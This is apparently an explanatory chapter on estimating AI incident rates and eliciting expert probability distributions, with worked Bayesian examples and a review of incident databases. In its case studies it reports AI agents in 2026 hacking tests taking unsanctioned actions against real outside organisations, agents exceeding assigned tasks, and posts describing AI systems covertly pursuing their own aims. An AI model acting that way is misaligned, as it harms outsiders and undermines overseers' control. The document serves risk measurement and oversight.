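# Eliciting probability distributions for AI risk, incident rates and misuse frequencies

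## Rates, probabilities and distributions

Elicitation is a structured procedure for turning a person's knowledge into numbers with stated uncertainty. Risk analysts use it when they need a probability or frequency that they cannot get by counting. For AI, they may need to estimate how often criminals will use a language model to break into a company's network next year, how likely an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) is to destroy data it should have left alone, and what either event would cost. Few of these harms have a record long enough to give a rate, so the estimates rely on the judgement of experts and forecasters.

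An expert can give a point estimate, which is a single number with no stated uncertainty, or a full distribution, which shows how likely the expert thinks each possible value is. Two people with the same point estimate can hold very different distributions, and they should then react differently to the same news.

### Why analysts ask experts

The practice of estimating probabilities for rare technological disasters comes from nuclear and aerospace engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) cites the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's analysts split a reactor accident into smaller failures, assigned each one a probability and combined the results. This method works when engineers can list the ways a machine can fail, but nobody has such a list for AI systems that people use for open-ended work.

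Tests and incident records supply part of the missing information. Benchmarks, which are standardised tests of AI models, can show that a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or with what consequences. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records often lack the detail needed to tell whether AI made a difference. For example, Jackson and colleagues note that public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution. They expect the problem to grow because, as attackers use AI routinely, analysts will have fewer attacks without AI to compare against.

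Experts can weigh fragmentary evidence together, and analysts have relied on them in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies. Expert elicitation is slow, expensive and open to cognitive biases, and it usually needs an experienced facilitator. Experts also struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from. Elicitation can therefore supplement tests and records, but can't replace them.

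### Who wants the numbers

Much of the demand comes from regulation. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models carry "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. These companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose.

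The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, gives the wording on risk estimation as it stood in late August 2026. Measure 3.3 requires signatories to model each systemic risk, and Measure 3.4 requires them to "estimate the probability and severity of harm". Both measures require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", but neither names a method. Signatories may express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, so a company can meet the format requirement with the word "moderate" or with a range of percentages set against a range of damages in euros. The Code suggests expert interviews, panels and incident databases as sources of information.

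Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and they may again use distributions, surveys and aggregate forecasts. When they set a safety margin, they consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other things. A company can know that accuracy only if it has made estimates that can be checked against later events.

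Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. This has practical effects in biology, where companies use such different methods, baselines and reporting formats that regulators can hardly compare their evaluations, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. Some work towards common practice has begun. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants in a taskforce of signatories discussed combining companies' forecasts into an industry view. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the Commission's AI Office has also set up a consortium to model the cyber risks of advanced AI and develop evaluation tools.

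These questions are now a legal matter. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that the AI Office's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026 and that the office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The size of such a risk also depends on its probability, which no law specifies.

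### Three kinds of quantity

Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies this definition to AI. Estimating risk numerically requires three kinds of quantity, which people easily confuse in conversation.

A single event either happens or does not, and its probability is a number between 0 and 1. An example is the probability that a particular phishing campaign, written with an AI system and aimed at one hospital, obtains at least one password.

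An incident rate is the expected number of events of a defined kind per unit of exposure. Exposure can be a year, a deployment or a test run. For example, the expected number of AI-written phishing campaigns per hospital per year is a rate. Unlike a probability, a rate can be larger than 1, and it can't be interpreted without its unit.

The size of a harm is an amount, such as the cost in euros of one successful campaign. It has no fixed upper limit, and an expert may consider values from a few thousand euros to many millions possible.

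### What "2 incidents a year" leaves open

Suppose a company is about to release a customer-service agent and asks two analysts how often the agent will leak a customer's data. Ana has records of ten comparable products over two years, with 40 leaks in 20 product-years of exposure. Ben has only a rough sense of how such systems behave. Both estimate 2 leaks a year.

When asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the true rate, Ana gives 1.5 to 2.5 and Ben gives 0.1 to 6. Ana's range expresses good knowledge of the rate and Ben's expresses very little, a difference that the single number doesn't show.

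Neither range describes how many leaks the company will see next year. Even an analyst who knew the rate was exactly 2 a year could not predict the count, because leaks come at irregular times. If leaks occur independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. With a rate of 2, chance variation then leaves about 14% of years without a leak and produces five or more leaks in about 5% of years. The width of Ben's range for the rate comes from lack of knowledge, also called epistemic uncertainty. Records can reduce this uncertainty but not the chance variation in yearly counts.

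A forecast of next year's count has to include both, so Ana and Ben should make different forecasts although they named the same rate:

| | Chance of no leak next year | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rate known to be exactly 2 | 14% | 5% |
| Ana | 14% | 6% |
| Ben | 33% | 13% |

Ana knows so much that her forecast nearly matches the ideal one. Ben has to allow for a true rate close to zero or one of 5 or 6, so extreme years are more likely in his forecast. A questionnaire must therefore make clear whether experts should estimate the rate or the number of events in a given year. An expert who estimates the wrong quantity will give a range that is too wide or too narrow, even if their judgement is sound.

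With AI, lack of knowledge is often the larger part of the uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues attribute it to missing historical data, outsiders' lack of access to the models, and the practice of building models by fitting billions of internal values to data, which leaves developers without a complete blueprint of the result.

If events occur at a steady rate of r per year, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e⁻ʳ. For r = 2 that is 86%, and for r = 0.02 it is 1.98%. The rate and the probability are almost equal for rare events, which is why people so often use one word for both.

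### Quantiles, mean, median and mode

Experts usually describe a distribution by a few quantiles, because nobody can write down a probability for each of infinitely many possible rates. A quantile is a value with a stated share of the probability below it. Ben's 5% quantile is 0.1 and his 95% quantile is 6, so he gives a 5% chance to rates below 0.1 and another 5% to rates above 6.

A "best guess" can mean the median, the mean or the mode. The median is the 50% quantile, so the true value is as likely to lie above it as below. The mean is the average of all possible values, each weighted by its probability. The mode is the most likely value, at the peak of the curve.

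Ana's mode (1.95), median (1.98) and mean (2) nearly coincide. Ben's distribution is skewed, or lopsided, with a peak at zero and a long tail towards high rates. Its mode is therefore 0, while its median is 1.4 and its mean is 2. If three experts who all shared Ben's beliefs were asked how many leaks a year they expect, they could answer "none", "1.4" and "2" and appear to disagree.

Sizes of harm are often far more skewed than this. Suppose a type of breach costs €10,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and €100 million in the remaining case. The median and the mode are both €10,000, but the mean is about €1.01 million, almost all of it from the rare case. An insurer who must cover the total bill over many breaches needs the mean, while a manager who wants to know what a typical breach costs needs the median. An expert who is asked only "what is your estimate?" has to guess which of the two to give.

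### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Experts also have to revise their numbers when evidence arrives, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the revision. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The theorem then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false.

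Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an AI company's accounts belongs to a criminal hacker, and that the company's monitoring software flags 90% of the hackers' accounts and 2% of the innocent ones. The base rate is how often something occurs in a comparable class of cases, before considering the evidence on a particular case. Here it is 1 in 1,000, which gives prior odds of 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio for a flag is 90% divided by 2%, or 45. The posterior odds that a flagged account belongs to a criminal hacker are therefore 45 to 999, a probability of about 4.3%.

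Counting accounts gives the same result. Among a million accounts, 1,000 are criminal, and 900 of these are flagged. The other 999,000 are innocent, and 19,980 of these are flagged. Of the 20,880 flagged accounts, 900 are criminal, or 4.3%.

If a second check with the same accuracy also flags the account, and its errors are independent of the first check's, the odds rise by another factor of 45, to 2,025 to 999, or a probability of about 67%. If both checks tend to wrongly flag the same innocent accounts, the second flag raises the odds by a factor of less than 45.

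People can depart from Bayes' theorem by giving the prior too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect, or by giving new evidence too little weight, which they call conservatism (here the word doesn't mean caution about risk).

### Updating a proportion: the beta distribution

Unlike the account, which was either criminal or not, a proportion or a rate can take any value in a range. To apply Bayes' theorem, we multiply the prior weight of each value by the probability of the data if that value were true, then rescale the results so that they total 1. For two families of distributions, this takes only a couple of additions.

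The beta distribution describes uncertainty about a proportion x between 0 and 1. It has two settings, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Its curve has the shape xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹. If testers see k events in n independent trials, the probability of that result is proportional to xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two expressions only adds up the exponents, so the posterior is again a beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) after k events in n trials becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

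Suppose an expert gives a Beta(2, 18) prior for the share of test runs in which an AI agent goes beyond its assigned task. The prior's mean is 10%, and she is 90% sure that the share lies between 2% and 23%. Testers then run the agent 20 times, and it goes beyond its task in 3 runs (15%). Her posterior is Beta(5, 35), with a mean of 12.5% and a 90% range from 5% to 22%.

The new mean lies exactly halfway between her old mean and the observed 15% because a + b acts as a count of earlier trials. Her prior had the weight of 20 imagined runs, and the testers added 20 real ones. With a prior of Beta(20, 180), which also has a mean of 10%, the same test would have raised her mean only to 10.5%.

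### Updating a rate: the gamma distribution

For a rate, which has no upper limit, the corresponding tool is the gamma distribution. Gamma(a, b) has a mean of a/b, and its curve over the possible rates r has the shape rᵃ⁻¹e⁻ᵇʳ. Here a behaves like a number of past events and b like the exposure in which they occurred. The probability of k events in exposure t is proportional to rᵏe⁻ʳᵗ, provided the events follow the Poisson pattern, and the exponents add up as before:

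Gamma(a, b) after k events in exposure t becomes Gamma(a + k, b + t)

Ana's distribution was Gamma(40, 20), for 40 leaks in 20 product-years. Ben's was Gamma(1, 0.5), as if he had seen one leak in half a year. Both have a mean of 2 leaks per year. The company then releases its agent, which leaks data 5 times in the first year.

Ana's distribution becomes Gamma(45, 21), with a mean of 2.1 leaks a year, and Ben's becomes Gamma(6, 1.5), with a mean of 4. They began with the same point estimate, saw the same evidence and applied the same theorem, but Ben's estimate doubled while Ana's hardly changed. Both updates are correct, though an observer who had recorded only their best guesses might think that Ana ignored the evidence or that Ben overreacted to it.

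Experts can use these families without having counts in mind. Jackson and colleagues describe a risk-modelling method that fits beta distributions to the probabilities experts give. Analysts often prefer to model the size of a harm with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve.

The updating rules assume that incidents are independent and occur at a constant rate, and both assumptions may fail for AI. Incidents may cluster, for example when a newly published trick works against thousands of deployments in the same week. Five leaks with a common cause are weaker evidence of a high rate than five separate ones, but the gamma rule gives the same update for both. The rate may also change. Jackson and colleagues list rapid growth in capability among the features that distinguish AI from older technologies, and each new version of a model can make its predecessor's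 record less relevant. Ana should give her 20 product-years full weight only if the ten older products resemble the new one and whoever kept the records used the same definition of a leak.

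## Defining the event and building a base rate from incident records

Ana's record of 40 leaks in 20 product-years was useful because somebody had decided what counts as a leak and kept track of the products in use. Public records of AI harm usually have no such exposure figure, and their definitions seldom match the analyst's question. The analyst therefore has to define the event before using the records to estimate its rate.

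### From a worry to a question with an answer

Nobody can score the forecast "AI agents will do serious damage at companies", because two people could look back at the same year and disagree about whether it came true. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, offer a template for countable questions. It names who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. A forecast also needs a severity floor, a rule for what counts as caused by AI, and a source that will settle the answer. The worry about agents could become:

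| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Each year in which an EU company with at least 250 employees lets an AI agent change its live customer database |
| Event | The agent deletes customer records that its task did not cover |
| Severity floor | Restoring the records costs at least €100,000 |
| Role of AI | The agent issued the command itself; bad advice to an employee does not count |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
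| Source | The companies' incident logs, as an auditor finds them on 31 December 2028 |

The floor is in euros because people disagree about what words like "serious" mean. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, but the result gives little reason to judge a forecast by whether the harm was "serious".

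The rule for how AI must be involved matters just as much. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system is "implicated". The OECD, which runs its own incident monitor, accepts harms that AI led to "directly or indirectly". Neither definition requires that the harm would not have happened without AI. A pensioner who loses money to a cloned voice might have lost it to a human caller anyway. Estimating uplift, the change in a risk that access to AI causes, requires a comparison with a world without the AI system, and a list of incidents doesn't contain one.

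The auditor waits a year because reports arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average delay of 170 days between event and report in the self-driving car incidents it studied.

A question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues treat many partial matches and few full ones as a sign of this. If a search finds thirty deletions but none above €100,000, the analyst can lower the floor, estimate the rate of all deletions, and separately estimate what share would exceed €100,000.

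### What the existing records count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection built mostly from news articles. Contributors submit the articles, and human editors group those about the same event under a numbered incident. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions then in the database, so the record depends a good deal on what a fairly small group of people reads.

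New entries are arriving faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, and Atherton's February 2026 roundup lists 108 for November 2025 to January 2026. Judging by the numbering, 109 more were added from February to April 2026. Another 148 followed from May to July, bringing the numbering to Incident 1618 by the end of July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

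The yearly figures rise too. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that reported incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. TechRound reports 346 cases for 2025, citing a count by the news site Cybernews. These totals are provisional because the database's editors keep adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

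The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is about ten times as large. Software compiles it from clusters of news articles, and it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't. Earlier in 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it. By mid-September the total was about 17,629. The total can also fall. The OECD's page showed about 17,048 when its newest entry was dated two days later.

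Many of these entries aren't events a forecaster could count. On 12 September 2026 the monitor gained two hazard entries about what appears to be the same call by heads of AI companies to slow development. Its software processes news in a four-day window, so a follow-up article a week later can become a new event. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for chatbot cases involving self-harm in the United States in 2025, they found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories.

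The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort AIID incidents by cause, type of harm and severity, but adds no events of its own. For a base rate, it is mainly useful for showing how the mix of incidents changes. MIT AI Risk Repository finds that the share of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, so a growth rate for all AI incidents is a poor guide to the growth of any one kind.

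OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on misuse of their own services. These cover cases their staff detected, including some they stopped before any harm occurred. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that the number of reported cases rises when a company invests more in detection, and that the criteria for detecting and reporting a case may change. But the companies have a great advantage over the public databases, because they can collect comprehensive data on incidents in their own systems, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, and they know how much people use those systems.

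### Why more reports need not mean a higher rate

The number of reports depends on three factors:

expected reports = exposure × events per unit of exposure × share of events that reach the record

Only the middle factor is the incident rate. The last factor is a product, which Mengesha and colleagues describe as a funnel with six stages. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it. The report then has to enter the database, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If 80% of events get through each stage, 26% reach the database. If every stage improves to 90%, 53% reach it, and the number of recorded incidents roughly doubles even though the danger hasn't changed.

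Some harms are much more likely than others to enter incident records. A chatbot's shocking answer in English may go viral within hours, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country with little press coverage may never make the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, so comparisons between companies are biased too.

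Press attention can raise or lower the share of events that get reported. Public interest in AI brings more reports, but journalists may lose interest in a type of incident once it becomes routine. The editors' own research also affects which incidents are recorded. At least 13 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, because Atherton became curious about election coverage there and worked backwards through the local press. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

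California offers a rare chance to check news-based counts against official records. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID from 2019 to early 2025. The AIID never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Between December 2020 and November 2024, AIID incidents per million miles seemed to fall while the raw count stayed flat, but there were so few incidents that the fall could be due to chance.

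Exposure can change the picture even when harm really is increasing. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots in 2024 and 2025 while seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
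| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

The total number of harmful conversations rose, but their share of all conversations fell, and the sixfold rise in AIID entries matches neither trend. The estimates are rough because they extrapolate from OpenAI's figures to all other chatbots. After allowing for errors of a factor of 2 in the harm and 1.5 in the exposure, the researchers found only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

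Deliberate misuse is even harder to count, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and victims rarely report the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine a trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. New reporting laws may not help outsiders much. Under the EU's rules, reports on serious incidents go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine or publish them. California's SB 53 doesn't require incident reports to be made public either.

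### Correcting for missed cases

Suppose a search finds 12 reports of an event in one year, and people who know the sector think that between 10% and 60% of such events get reported. Dividing the reports by the detection probability gives the number of events:

12 / 0.6 = 20 and 12 / 0.1 = 120

If the detection probability is between 10% and 60%, the 12 reports imply 20 to 120 events. An analyst who needs a single number can use the mean, which is 43 events if every value in that range is equally likely. This is higher than the 34 events implied by the average detection probability of 35%, because low detection probabilities raise the result by more than high ones reduce it.

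The range of 20 to 120 doesn't account for chance variation in the number of reports. A year with 12 reports is compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected number of reports anywhere from about 6 to 21. Combining the extremes of both ranges gives an expected 10 to 210 events a year. This is deliberately pessimistic, since both extremes are unlikely to occur together, but it shows how little we can learn from 12 reports when detection is poor.

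The detection probability has to be estimated from separate evidence. A mandatory record, like California's, can provide this for one sector. Another method, capture–recapture, uses the overlap between two lists. If one list has 12 events, another has 10 and they share 4, the second list includes a third of the events on the first. If it also includes a third of all events, the total is about 30. This works only if the lists are independent. The AIID and the OECD's monitor probably aren't, because they draw on many of the same news sources. Both then include the famous cases and miss the obscure ones, so the estimate is too low.

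For some harms, outsiders can barely put a limit on the share of incidents that go unreported. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects posts on X in which users describe AI systems covertly pursuing their own aims. The true rate is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, but the study concludes that only developers' internal monitoring could show by how much. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends reporting bounds that widen with the share of unreported incidents. It also favours logs of near misses (failures that somebody caught in time). Such logs capture failures that never become news, and aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses.

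### Counting the 2026 test incidents

Even with complete records, analysts have to decide what counts as one incident. In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real outsiders during tests of the agents' hacking abilities. The OECD's monitor covers breaches by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in one entry, dated 14 September, so anyone counting entries would count those breaches as a single incident.

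The count also depends on the unit. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports three organisations and three models. Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) adds a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September. OpenAI's agents attacked one company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, so the count is one by victim and about 700 by agent.

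The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published enough detail to show the problem within a single case. These counts come from AISI's own summary, from Scientific American, and from the technical paper that Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes:

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Security incidents that AISI declared | 1 |
| Models that took unsanctioned action | 2 of 7 |
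| Runs with at least one unsanctioned action | 10 of 122 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 |
| Known cases of real-world harm | 0 |

An insurer covering the outside organisations should count the organisations harmed, a laboratory measuring how often a test goes wrong should count runs, and an engineer looking for faults to repair should count root causes. Public records rarely identify root causes. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice would have committed companies to include a root cause analysis in their reports to the authorities.

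Root causes also matter for the forecast because events with a common cause aren't independent. Suppose a certain mistake in setting up tests happens once a year on average and exposes three organisations each time, so that the expected number is three organisations a year. If the exposures were independent, a year with none would have a probability of 5% and a year with six or more a probability of 8%. Because they come in groups of three, these probabilities are 37% and 26%. A quiet year is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a forecaster who ignores the grouping will underestimate the chance of both quiet years and bad ones. It is safer to estimate the rate of causes and then the number of victims per cause.

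### A rate with a denominator: 10 runs in 122

Runs are the only unit in AISI's case with a known exposure. The beta rule for updating a proportion needs a prior, and analysts who want the data to dominate often use Beta(0.5, 0.5), which has the weight of one imagined run. Unsanctioned action occurred in 10 runs and not in the other 112, so the updated distribution is Beta(10.5, 112.5). Its mean is 10.5/123, or about 8.5%, and its 95% interval is roughly 4% to 14%.

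This interval assumes 122 independent runs with the same underlying probability, and both assumptions are doubtful. Scientific American reports that 17 of the 19 actions came from runs of one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with such actions, and five of the seven models had no such runs. If each model had an equal share of the runs, about 17, the rate for Mythos 5 would be around 50%, and no model would have a rate of 8.5%. The runs could also affect one another, because some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

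One way to account for the runs being related is to give the data less weight. If the 122 runs contain only as much information as 20 independent ones, the same observed share gives a mean of about 10% and an interval from 1.5% to 26%. Using either 20 or 122 is a judgement about how much information the related runs contain.

Neither interval applies to the ordinary use of these models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that neither model was commercially available in the configuration that AISI tested. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and set them a hacking challenge, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it had switched off the filters that block misuse. A customer's agent that sorts invoices has a different task, different safeguards and different access. Its incident rate per task is probably far lower, but people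 may run it millions of times, so the total number of incidents is not necessarily far lower.

The denominator also introduces a selection effect, because all 122 runs come from the one evaluation to which AISI traced the incident. A rate for all of the institute's testing would also have to include runs from evaluations in which nothing went wrong.

### When there are no events

Many of the harms that worry people most have not happened in the records at all. Suppose a company has run an agent for 400 machine-months without the event in question. The observed rate is zero, but a low positive rate could easily produce the same record. To find an upper limit, look for the rate at which 400 empty months would have had only a 5% chance:

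e⁻⁴⁰⁰ʳ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/400 = 0.0075 per month

This shortcut is called the rule of three. After n units of exposure without an event, the upper 95% bound on the rate is about 3/n, which here is one event per 133 machine-months.

A best guess would be lower than the upper bound. A gamma prior that treats all rates as equally plausible gives the same bound and a mean of 1/400. A prior that gives more weight to low rates, the counterpart of Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives a mean of 1/800 and an upper bound of about 1.9/400. The choice of prior matters when there are no recorded events, so the analyst should state it.

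Missed cases loosen the bound. If the company would have noticed only half of the events, the 400 months count as 200, and the bound doubles to 3/200. Shared causes loosen it too. If the 400 months come from 400 agents that all ran during the same month, they provide little evidence about a fault that affects every agent simultaneously once every two years.

AISI knows of no real-world harm from its 122 runs. If the runs were independent and AISI would have noticed any harm, the rule of three puts the rate of harm in such tests below about 2.5% per run. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the absence of biological weapons attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on their frequency. Ten years without an attack of a defined kind would give a bound of 0.3 attacks a year. That is too high to be reassuring, and it is based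 on a period when attackers had little or no help from AI.

This method cannot establish very low rates. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that catastrophic failure conditions must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that by observation alone, an airline would need three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years of flying for a single aircraft. Analysts have to break such rare events into more frequent parts.

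### Choosing among reference classes

A base rate is calculated from a reference class, the set of past cases the analyst treats as comparable. A company about to release a coding agent could use its own previous agent, other companies' coding agents, or all software that can change a customer's files. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but may contain no events, and broadening it adds data from less relevant cases.

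Listing several reference classes before looking up their rates makes it harder for an analyst to pick the class that supports the answer they want. The analyst can then ask of each class whether the harm arises in the same way as in the event being forecast, whether the agents have similar access and safeguards, and whether the record keepers used the same definition and looked equally hard for cases. A class in which the harm arises in a very different way should get little weight, however many cases it has.

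Suppose two classes remain and seem equally relevant. The company's previous agent deleted files wrongly in 2 of 1,000 tasks, and other companies' agents did so in 30 of 1,000. Each record gives a fairly precise rate, but the two differ by a factor of 15. There are two obvious ways to combine them:

| Method | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the counts (32 in 2,000) | 1.6% | 1.1% to 2.2% |
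| Give each class a 50% chance of being the right one | 1.6% | 0.06% to 4.0% |

Adding up the counts produces the narrower interval, but that interval contains neither 0.2% nor 3%. The calculation assumes that all 2,000 tasks share one common rate, which is clearly inconsistent with the data. The second method preserves the difference between the two rates, but it assigns almost no probability to the values between them, where a new agent's rate could well fall. An analyst who considers those values plausible should use one broad distribution over the whole range.

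Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the classes disagree so much that the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That rule is sensible for publishing trends, where a false rise or fall could mislead people. But a company deciding whether to release an agent can't abstain, because releasing it and holding it back both depend on some view of the risk. A distribution from 0.01% to 5% at least shows that the company can't rule out one wrongful deletion in every 20 tasks.

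## Asking one expert for a distribution

A company whose records give estimates that differ by a factor of 15 can ask an expert on such systems. Suppose the expert is Carla, an engineer who investigates failures of AI agents. A facilitator wants her probability distribution for the expected number of times a year that agents at 1,000 EU companies delete customer records when doing so isn't part of their task, with each incident costing at least €100,000.

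The facilitator briefs the expert on the base rate and has her practise on questions with known answers. He then asks for her lowest and highest plausible values before her best guess, and for her reasons. Finally, he fits a curve to her answers, shows her what it implies and lets her revise them.

### Briefing and practice

Showing Carla the records has a drawback, because people tend to stay close to any number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, tested it on about 180 people who attended his courses. He asked them for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and the probability that they had more than 2 million. People who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on both questions than people who saw the 2 million question first, although the number in a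 question was not evidence about the answer.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) were wary of anchoring, so in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* they supplied past data only where the data were public and the question was unclear without them. That is too strict for rare AI incidents, because an expert without a base rate falls back on the cases that come to mind most easily. O'Hagan expects these to be recent cases and ones the expert worked on herself. Carla investigates failures professionally, so she can recall many. The facilitator can limit anchoring by showing her several reference classes, say one with 2 incidents a year and another with 9, along with the exposure behind each and the share of cases that the records probably miss.

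For practice, Carla gives 80% intervals for quantities that the facilitator knows and she doesn't, such as the number of collisions that self-driving car companies reported in California in a particular month. If she is well calibrated, about 8 in 10 of her intervals will contain the true value. Ten questions are a weak test, though, because even a perfectly calibrated expert has a 12% chance that six or fewer intervals will contain it. With 20 questions, the chance of 12 or fewer is 3%.

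Practice can still expose severe overprecision, or giving intervals that are too narrow. O'Hagan cites studies in which as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value. He notes that some of these studies may overstate the problem, because researchers may pick facts that are surprising, and even sensible intervals will often miss those. Some experts also give narrow ranges to look knowledgeable, while others give wide ones because they fear the consequences of being wrong.

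### One belief in four formats

The facilitator now has to choose a question format. Here is how Carla would answer in four common formats if she always reported the same belief:

| Format | Carla's answers |
|---|---|
| Four questions (IDEA) | Lowest 1, highest 15, best guess 4, confidence 80% |
| Quantiles (SHELF) | 1% quantile 0.3, 99% quantile 45, median 3.9, quartiles 1.9 and 7.9 |
| Preset bins | Below 1: 10%; 1 to 2: 17%; 2 to 5: 33%; 5 to 15: 30%; above 15: 10% |
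| Several point predictions | 4 if errors in both directions cost the same; 15 if guessing too low costs nine times as much; 1 if guessing too high does |

Apart from rounding, these answers describe a single curve. Real people are less consistent, and the question format affects both the width and position of the distribution they give.

### Lowest, highest, best guess, confidence

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is designed for panels, but each member starts by answering alone, so its questions also suit a single expert. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017) note in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* that facilitators can run it remotely on a modest budget. Murray and colleagues adopted the protocol for their AI risk models.

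The facilitator asks Carla for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and her best guess, in that order. He then asks how confident she is that the true value lies between her two limits. He asks for the limits first because people who start with a best guess may anchor on it and set their limits too close to it.

In the older three-point format, the facilitator sets the confidence level and the expert gives limits to match it. People are bad at this. O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow, which usually takes 33 minutes. Some had to name a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others a time they were "almost sure" of beating. The average answer was about 90 minutes, whichever question came first. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people hear "95%" as "very likely" and choose a range accordingly. In IDEA's fourth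 question, experts instead state how confident they are that the range they have already given contains the true value.

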